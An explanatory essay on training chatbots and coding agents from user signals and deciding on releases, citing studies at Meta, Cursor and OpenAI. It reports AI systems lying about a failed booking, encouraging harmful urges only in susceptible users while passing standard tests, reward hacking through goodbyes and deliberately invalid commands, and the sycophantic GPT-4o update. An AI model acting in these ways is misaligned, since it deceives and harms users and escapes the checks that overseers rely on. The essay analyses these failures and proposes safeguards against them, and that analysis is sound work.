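Only the net wins for 20-word replies and for joy are significant at the 5 percent level. Choosing messages likely to get any reply did worst. It won no more comparisons than the ordinary bot and raised the share of controversial messages from 17 to 24.5 percent, perhaps because provoked users write back. Choosing for joy halved the share to 8.5 percent. These percentages seem to come from 200 messages each. If so, the rise has a margin of error of about 8 points and could be chance, but the fall is less likely to be. Pang and colleagues warn that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

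No users talked to the new versions, so the study doesn't show whether selecting for user replies would have brought in more of them. It also didn't measure accuracy, and the most joyful of 20 responses can still be false. Its closest measure to accuracy was insincerity, which included deceit and stayed between 19 and 22.5 percent whichever signal the classifier used.

### Simulated users with a weakness for bad advice

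*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users, because training a chatbot on real people to see whether it learns to manipulate them would be unethical. The main experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated them. The researchers then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only single answers labelled good or bad, as a thumbs button provides.

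The test closest to a question of correctness involved booking a trip. The assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error. Over a few rounds of training, the model stopped mentioning it. Instead, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. Like the shop owner, these users rate an answer before they can find out that it's wrong.

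In another test, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use or violence. At first, all of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges. The researchers then made only 2 percent respond that way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2 percent and behave properly with everyone else. It told the two groups apart using cues in the users' background descriptions, which portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or dependent. It still treated the two groups differently when the descriptions left out these traits.

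Random checks can easily miss behaviour like this. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain two of them on average, and 13 percent of such samples would contain none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the behaviour. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same on these tests as the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking test, though, the resulting model tried to talk users out of travelling in subtler ways instead of lying.

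Training also changed the reasons the model gave. When the researchers let the therapy model write out its thinking before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never used or rewarded these written thoughts. Someone grading the steps might find them coherent even though they are a rationalisation.

These experiments show that such behaviour can develop, but not how often it develops in real products. The researchers chose situations in which harmful answers would earn good ratings, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, but all the models are old and small by current standards. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead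 annotators on factual and coding questions.

### Love reactions at Meta AI

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a real product, the Meta AI chatbot. They used a million examples to train a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a "love" emoji. Users give that emoji to only about one answer in 1,000, so the researchers raised the share of answers with it to 10 percent of the examples.

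They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight given to predicted love. During training, each version repeatedly generated four answers to a prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the A/B test, each version answered about a million prompts.

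| | No love reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent gain amounts to 28 more love reactions per 100,000 answers. Its 95 percent interval is about 19 to 37 percent, and the interval for the moderate version is 0.7 to 19 percent. The true intervals are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the test assigned users to versions and one user can send many prompts.

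The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking, which means raising a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. People often give a love reaction to the last message of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when a user's message was unclear. Both love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

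The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. The share of answers containing "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points. If each extra goodbye doubled the chance of a love reaction, love reactions would rise by only about 2 percent. Other farewells would add something, but most of the 28 percent gain must have come from something else, probably tone. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Removing the goodbyes would therefore still leave a model trained mainly to sound nicer.

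Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. The differences between scores are more meaningful. If they are typical of individual prompts, the helpfulness model predicts that the baseline's answer would be preferred to the aggressive version's about 56 percent of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52 percent. The loss may also be partly due to the larger weight on love leaving less room to improve helpfulness, even if friendlier answers do not themselves reduce it.

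The reward model predicted love reactions well. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in love reactions in A/B tests. It also predicted rises of 18 and 33 percent for the two love-trained versions, both within the margins of error of the actual results. But Han and colleagues found that it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They recommend using it to approve releases only alongside separate checks, including one for factuality. Their published results don't include a factuality score for any of the three versions.

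### How Meta trained its AI characters

The longest public record concerns Meta's AI characters. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind them, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. The team wanted to increase engagement, but a training algorithm can't directly optimize next week's message count, so they trained mainly on annotators' choices of the more engaging answer and used predicted user reactions as a supplement.

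Each new version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Collect conversations with the current model, both from users and from staff and contractors who test it.
2. Remove private and unsafe material and near-duplicates, then balance the rest. At least 10 percent of the samples must be the first turn of a conversation, and no character may supply more than 3 percent.
3. Have annotators choose the more engaging of two answers, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers.
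4. Train reward models on the annotators' choices, and separate classifiers on users' reactions.
5. Generate several answers to recent user prompts and keep the highest-scoring one if it passes a threshold. This is called rejection sampling.
6. Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these answers and other data, fix urgent problems of safety and style, then apply reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores.
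7. Compare the result with the previous version on test prompts, then run an A/B test for a week.

The team repeated the cycle because the reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' judgments in 72.5 percent of that month's comparisons of fixed conversations, but in only 57.5 percent of December's. Fresh prompts also helped. In an A/B test of two models trained from the same starting point, the one trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations had 10.6 percent more engagement depth and 1.6 percent more breadth than the one trained on older prompts.

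### Engagement gains

Before launch, the team relied mostly on annotators, who preferred version 7 to GPT-4o in 46 percent of comparisons, up from 37 percent for version 3. The table shows the results after launch. The breadth and depth figures are changes relative to the model then in use. The win rate is how often the reward model rated the new version's answer above the previous version's, on prompts from internal testers and from users.

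| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal prompts | Win rate, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

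Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but their figures are a little less favourable, because breadth fell slightly in version 8. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains in both. That is still a good record for A/B tests on a mature product, and it shows that a company can repeatedly raise engagement by training on predicted preferences.

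Some of the gains came from images. Version 9 let users ask for them, and this feature alone raised breadth by 1.7 percent over a text-only version, which equals the entire gain reported for version 9. In version 10, the model began adding images unprompted, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for that version's gain. Neither result shows that the model's conversation or reasoning improved.

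The characters also got better at following instructions. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent, according to a model judge. Annotators had marked such answers and rewritten some of them, so this improvement probably came more from direct correction than from engagement. From version 1 to version 8, the share of answers with positive sentiment rose from 47 to 63 percent.

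### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 was the biggest improvement when the reward model scored answers to user prompts, with a win rate of 70.7 percent. But engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and breadth didn't change. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards kinds of answer that the reward model could no longer score accurately. Gao and colleagues measured the same over-optimisation in the laboratory, using a gold score instead of actual engagement.

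The paper also mentions overuse of emojis as a cause. But in the full table of results, emojis appear in 16.7 percent of version 12's answers, compared with 15.9 percent for version 11 and 27.8 percent for version 1. Emojis don't explain the failure on these numbers, though the charts may use a different set of prompts.

The team responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65 percent, and ideally around 60. They say versions 13 to 15 followed it, but version 14 reached 68.1 percent on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11, at 66.5 percent, had the second largest. The rule would have blocked both if it had been in force from the start. A high win rate can mean that the new model is exploiting flaws in the reward model or that it is much better, and the win rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

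The gap between the two win rates was a better warning. Version 12 had a gap of 27 points, with an internal win rate below 50 percent. The next largest gap was 11 points, for version 14. One failure is too few to set a threshold, but a model that looks much better on one set of prompts and worse on another needs investigation before release. The same check would be useful for a reference score, by comparing gains on the training prompts with gains on prompts from another source.

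### Why Meta did not train directly on predicted likes

Nie and colleagues first found predicted likes and predicted continuations promising. Both gave similar win rates to the annotator-based reward model, and their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. But version 12 is the one that users engaged with less, so that trend was hardly reassuring. The team decided that the predictions were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, because of the familiar biases in users' likes. Each bias suggests a way for a model to raise its score without giving a better answer:

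| Pattern in users' likes | What direct training could encourage |
|---|---|
| Users like the final answer, not the clarifying question before it | Long answers that guess what the user meant |
| Users press the button when they say goodbye | Flattery and farewells |
| Some kinds of chat get a higher share of positive reactions | Steering towards those kinds of chat |
| Satisfaction with earlier turns affects the prediction | Cheering the user up early and coasting afterwards |

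The first two match what happened at Meta AI, where models trained on love reactions asked fewer questions and said goodbye more. The third and fourth are less certain for this product, because training used fixed conversation histories and optimised only the last answer, so changing the subject or mood for later turns couldn't increase the model's reward. The biases would still make the scores less informative, because the scores would reflect the conversation more than the answer.

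The team kept predicted likes and continuations as extra scores for ranking candidate answers in rejection sampling, and dropped the other user signals. This limits the damage from a biased prediction, because the scores only affect which answers are selected from those that existing models generate. In reinforcement learning, training can keep moving the model towards the kinds of answers that are scored too highly.

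The two Meta teams disagree less about training on reactions than their seemingly opposite conclusions suggest. Han and colleagues trained on the best of four answers, which is close to rejection sampling, and gave predicted love reactions a small weight alongside helpfulness and safety. They also counted love reactions as a success in themselves, whereas Nie and colleagues wanted engagement. Nie and colleagues report no A/B test of training directly on predicted likes, so their decision is based on the biases, a small study and the failure of version 12. They don't say whether they used predicted likes to train version 12.

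Removing the reward for a behaviour doesn't always stop the behaviour. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer earn a higher score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team now also cleans up the training prompts. Removing the reward for a warm tone may likewise fail to stop the model from using one.

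### The lower mathematics and coding scores

Version 7 did worse than its Llama baseline on every test of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding in the table. MATH contains competition problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python programming tasks.

| Test | Llama baseline | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.0% | 35.4% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
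| GSM8K | 95.1% | 80.0% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| GPQA | 46.7% | 26.5% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| MMLU | 83.6% | 72.3% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| HumanEval | 80.5% | 63.4% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| MBPP | 86.0% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

The drops of 17.5 points on MATH, 19.4 on MBPP and 7.4 on GPQA don't prove that training for engagement damages reasoning. Meta finished version 7 a week before the public launch, before large-scale user traffic, and developed it mainly using annotators' preferences. Those annotators chose the more engaging answer, so engagement may have contributed to the drops. But the training also taught the model to play characters, follow safety rules and generate images. Without a version trained on the same data minus the engagement preferences, nobody can tell how much each part of the training contributed.

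Version 14 scored higher than version 7 on MATH, GPQA, GSM8K and MMLU, even though Meta continued to optimise for engagement for months after launch, now with user traffic. The team deliberately mixed in Llama's own training data to protect these scores, which may have hidden a loss caused by engagement training. Mixing in such data may also be a practical remedy, if teams can train for engagement and keep their models' abilities by including enough data on other subjects.

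MBPP was the exception, falling from 70 percent in version 8 to 55.8 percent in version 14. Scores on HumanEval, which also tests short Python programs, barely changed, so a general loss of coding ability seems unlikely, though the paper doesn't investigate the cause.

These tests also don't cover the conversations themselves, so stable scores could hide new errors in open-ended answers, as in the Oxford warmth study. Nie and colleagues don't report how often the characters said something false to a user, before or after any of the A/B tests.

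### Accepted code as a signal

Programmers can check code by running it, so their decision to keep it may be closer to a real outcome than a like is. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes training on such decisions at Cursor, a code editor. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

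$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 percent. Unlike most rewards based on likes, this one can favour saying nothing. A chatbot trained only on thumbs up has no similar reason to admit that it doesn't know.

The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. That helps someone trying to concentrate, but it isn't evidence that the model writes better code. Cursor published no measure of whether the accepted code was correct.

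Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code at users' request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a cycle of about five hours in which they collect users' responses, update the model, test it for regressions and release it. In an A/B test, edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model was also 10.3 percent faster, which may have pleased users by itself. Jackson and colleagues did not report margins of error.

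Persistence is a better signal than acceptance because it gives mistakes some time to appear. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and many bugs take longer to show up. The database command that deletes every account would persist until someone ran it. Code can also persist because nobody looks at it again.

Training on live user behaviour produced two reward hacks in Cursor's Composer model. The team had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team changed the reward.

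Predicted likes had the opposite flaw and discouraged clarifying questions. Neither reward depended on whether the question was needed. A team that trains on user signals should therefore track how often its model asks questions, and have graders check on a sample of requests whether the model asked when it should have.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live training, because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving than a benchmark. This is persuasive for failures that users notice, such as an agent that won't edit anything, but not for those they miss. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, an assumption that reward hacking casts doubt on.

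Users who correct the code provide more information than users who accept or reject it, because the edited version shows what they wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) begins to develop a theory of learning from such edits. Another option is to reward the outcome directly. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, partly on tasks where an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. The model's tone can't affect whether the tests pass, but this training also led to unexpected reward hacking.

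## Combining the scores and deciding on a release

In April 2025, OpenAI considered releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update did well in automated tests and with test users, but some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI has described this decision in more detail than most companies have described similar ones.

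### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines the promising ones into a single update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's other rewards cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

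Before the release, OpenAI had this evidence about the combined model:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs, side-by-side votes, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model | Whether its behaviour seems helpful and appropriate | Some said it felt slightly off |
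| Sycophancy test | – | None in the release process |

OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

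*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much.

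The two accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a much more specific warning than a vague feeling. OpenAI's hands-on tests, which it calls "vibe checks", were the only part of the review that picked up the problem, though Willison took the name as more evidence that the AI industry runs on vibes.

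### What OpenAI established and what it called likely

OpenAI knows what it trained on, which tests it ran and why it released the model, so its account of these is good evidence. It was more tentative about why the model became sycophantic, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and saying that the changes "may have played a part" in combination. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

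OpenAI has published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct test. Even so, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI "discovered the culprit", which was giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, and OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". This explanation is plausible, since models trained on simulated users' ratings and on love reactions also changed for the worse. But the case can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. It also doesn't show that the updated model got more facts wrong, because neither of OpenAI's statements gives accuracy figures.

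Changes that look harmless separately could make a model flatter people when combined. Suppose the main reward scores a plain answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two new rewards each score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If a team adds either new reward alone, with 20 percent of the weight, the plain answer still leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points. If it adds both at 20 percent each, the main reward keeps 60 percent, and the flattering answer leads by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.2 points. A team should therefore test the combined model for sycophancy even if every change has passed by itself.

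### What OpenAI has done since

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try models early, and announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI has published the most about sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. The system card doesn't mention a separate grader for the evaluation. If the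 same grader supplied the reward and the test scores, the model may partly have learned what that grader overlooks.

OpenAI has been vaguer about user feedback. In August 2025, it said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measuring usefulness over the long term, but it didn't describe the change. It still trains on some user signals. GPT-5 launched with a router that chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model, and OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and measured correctness.

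The company's first statement after the rollback promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if flattery pleases people at first but annoys them with repetition. But longer-term measures can have the same bias as immediate feedback. HH also did better on daily returns, at least during the A/B test, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to an AI that took their side.

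Commercial pressure to raise engagement has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That goal gives staff a reason to favour whichever version people come back to, though it doesn't prove that anyone gave up accuracy for growth. It is also compatible with OpenAI's statement that it doesn't measure success by time spent.

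Some users continued to prefer GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among GPT-4o's fans, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day.

OpenAI's later tests focus on distress and dependence. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable answers by 65 to 80 percent. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced evaluations of emotional reliance and mental health, built around cases that OpenAI's models were handling badly. By September 2026, OpenAI was testing emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users and grading every reply, because some problems appear only late in a conversation (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The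 company has also become more open about updates. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it published a system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), for a new default model in August 2026.

Outside researchers have also found improvements. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, cites a study that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also cites research by Transluce, a nonprofit lab, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These findings don't show whether the newer models are better at correcting a calm user's arithmetic.

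### Why a weighted average misleads

OpenAI's decision came down to judgement. A team might hope to avoid that by combining its scores into one number, and the usual way is a weighted average. Suppose it gives accuracy and thumbs up equal weight:

| | Accuracy | Thumbs up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 60% | 72 |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 75 |

Model B wins, although it gives 20 wrong answers in every 100, 25 percent more than Model A's 16. At a million answers a day, that is 40,000 extra mistakes.

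Equal weights make one point of thumbs up worth one point of accuracy. Thumbs-up rates usually differ more between models than accuracy does, so they decide most comparisons. Suppose that across a company's candidate models, accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points, the thumbs-up rate has one of 5 points, and the two are unrelated. Thumbs up would then account for 25/(4 + 25), or 86 percent, of the variance in the average. The score would mostly measure popularity, even though the team thinks it is balanced. A would win only if accuracy had more than 71 percent of the weight.

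One apparent fix is to divide each score by its standard deviation, but the result then depends on which other models are in the comparison. A leads by 4/2 = 2 standard deviations on accuracy and B leads by 10/5 = 2 on thumbs up, so they tie. If someone adds a very inaccurate model with an ordinary thumbs-up rate, the standard deviation of accuracy grows, A's lead counts for less, and B wins, even though neither model's scores have changed.

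Such choices can change which model scores higher. Long answers tend to do better on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. It deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment but trails by 56.5 to 57.0 after it. Adjusting for length is sensible, but a somewhat smaller adjustment would have left GPT-5.5 ahead. OpenAI publishes both sets of scores and the average lengths, so readers can check this.

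The best argument for a weighted average is that teams face real trade-offs, and even an accurate product helps nobody if nobody wants to use it. Still, a team that wants to trade accuracy for popularity should say so plainly. In this example, it would have to defend accepting 4 more wrong answers per 100 in return for 10 more thumbs up.

### An accuracy floor

A safer rule is to reject any candidate that is less accurate than the current model by more than a small margin, and to consider user signals only for candidates that pass. If A is the current model and the margin is 2 points, B fails whatever its thumbs-up rate, because it is 4 points less accurate. If B is the current model, A passes, but the team can still keep B because the rule only limits losses in accuracy. A team that wants its model to improve should prefer the more accurate candidate unless the difference is negligible.

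A margin of zero wouldn't work, because even if two models were equally accurate, chance alone would put the new one behind in about half of all tests. Many teams instead block a release only if the drop in accuracy is statistically significant, but the smaller the test, the more likely it is to miss a real drop. With 200 questions per model, a new model whose accuracy had really fallen from 85 to 80 percent would show no significant drop 63 percent of the time, and the team would release it.

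A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, so that the new model passes only if the data rule out a drop as large as the margin. The number of questions each model must answer is roughly

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\;2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here *p* is the accuracy of both models if nothing has changed, and δ is the margin. The team also chooses two error rates. With a one-sided error of 5 percent, a model that is worse by the full margin passes only 5 percent of the time, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. With a power of 80 percent, a model that is exactly as good as the old one passes 80 percent of the time, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842. For an accuracy of 85 percent and a margin of 2 points,

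$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times 0.85\times 0.15}{0.02^2}\approx 3{,}940$$

A test of this size has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The new model passes if it scores at most about 0.7 points below the old one, because the lower end of the confidence interval then stays above −2 points.

| True change in accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 point better | 98% |
| None | 80% |
| 1 point worse | 34% |
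| 2 points worse | 5% |

A tighter margin requires many more graded questions. Ruling out a 5-point drop takes about 630 questions per model, while ruling out a 1-point drop takes nearly 15,800. A team with 600 graded questions can't claim that its new model is within 2 points of the old one, whatever their average scores. If graders mark a tenth of the right answers wrong and a tenth of the wrong answers right, a real drop of 2 points will look like 1.6, so a team that relies on an error-prone model judge needs a tighter margin.

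### Using the same questions for both models

The figure of 3,940 assumes that each model answers its own random set of questions. If both answer the same set, the team needs fewer, because a hard question lowers both scores and hardly affects the difference between them. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right make a difference. If *D* is the share of such questions and the models are equally accurate, the number needed is

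$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,D}{\delta^2}$$

| Questions that only one model gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 25.5% | 3,940 |
| 15% | 2,320 |
| 10% | 1,550 |
| 5% | 770 |

The first row gives the same number as before because two models that are each right 85 percent of the time would differ on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5 percent, of questions if their errors were unrelated. An update to an existing model usually makes many of the same mistakes as its predecessor, so it is quite possible that the two would differ on 10 percent of questions. The team would then need 1,550 questions in total instead of two sets of 3,940. It can estimate this share from a few hundred questions before deciding how many to grade.

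The questions still have to be independent. If a team writes 500 questions and rewords each one three times, it has 2,000 prompts but much less information than 2,000 separate questions would give.

### What a single floor misses

Suppose users state a wrong belief in 5 percent of the test questions, and the new model loses 10 points of accuracy on those and none on the rest. Overall accuracy falls by only half a point, and the model passes the test above more often than not. The Oxford warmth study found the largest accuracy losses when users stated wrong beliefs, so these questions need their own accuracy floor. The team might accept a wider margin for them, since a 5-point margin requires only about 630 questions per model at the same accuracy.

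Each extra floor makes it harder for a good model to pass. With five independent tests at 80 percent power each, a model just as good as the old one passes all five only 33 percent of the time. To raise that to 80 percent, the team would need about 80 percent more questions in every test. It is better to set only a few floors, for the failures that matter most.

A floor also depends on which model it uses for comparison. If each release is compared only with the one before, five releases that lose 1 point each add up to a loss of 5 points. The current model may also already have the fault that the team wants to prevent. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI replaced HH with a version from March called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's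 gains in mathematics, science and coding. An update no more sycophantic than GG would still have been sycophantic. Floors should therefore compare each release with a fixed standard or the best earlier version, as well as with the current model.

### Choosing a sycophancy test

An accuracy floor probably wouldn't have stopped HH's release, since OpenAI's offline evaluations included mathematics and coding and generally looked good. The release process needed a sycophancy test, though it isn't clear which one.

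*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that tests with the same label measure different things. SycEval checks whether a model gives in when users dispute its factual answers, and it ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT compares how often models and people giving advice validate the user, avoid being direct, accept the user's framing or endorse what the user did. It ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic. The two tests may have used different versions of Gemini, but the rankings don't have to conflict, because a model can give in easily on facts and still give frank advice. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own measure, yet ELEPHANT still found it substantially sycophantic.

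A team should therefore choose a test based on the behaviour it wants to prevent. These are some messages the shop owner might send, with the number of papers in Ye and colleagues' review that cover each kind of behaviour. Some papers cover several kinds.

| Message | Sycophantic answer | What the test needs | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure the two changes cancel out." | Agrees | Questions with known answers | 44 |
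| "Now that my prices are back to normal, what is 5 percent more?" | Does the sum without correcting her | Questions with a false premise | 11 |
| "My partner says I should raise my prices again. I'm right to ignore him, aren't I?" | Takes her side | Human judgements to compare with | 30 |
| "What do you think of my business plan?" | Praises a weak plan | Plans whose quality experts have graded | 12 |

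The first two are the most relevant to correct reasoning, and answer keys make them the easiest to score. But a team that used only the first kind of test could easily have released HH, whose reported faults were mostly flattery and emotional validation, which answer keys don't cover. For example, when a user jokingly asked HH about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential".

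For advice, the usual substitute for an answer key is a comparison with people's judgments. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum used in their experiments, whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51 percent of the time. The forum isn't always right, so the target shouldn't be zero, but a sharp rise in this rate from one version to the next would be a good reason to stop a release.

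Experts don't fully agree on what counts as sycophancy either. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 of them, and 94 percent agreed that it is a significant problem in current systems. Most counted flattery and undue agreement with a user's claims, even when the agreement was subtle, but they were divided on softened feedback and a reassuring tone. So passing a sycophancy test means little unless the team names the behaviours it tested.

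As in the validation study, some of the test users should be right. If they were all wrong, a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. If the team trains on a sycophancy score, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, it needs different prompts and preferably a different grader for the release decision.

### The order of the checks

For a product that people rely on for correct answers, the checks could go in this order:

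1. Write down the margins and the comparison models before anyone sees the results.
2. Test accuracy overall, and separately for users who state a wrong belief.
3. Run the sycophancy tests on the final combined model.
4. If expert testers object, hold the release until someone has turned their objection into test prompts and run them.
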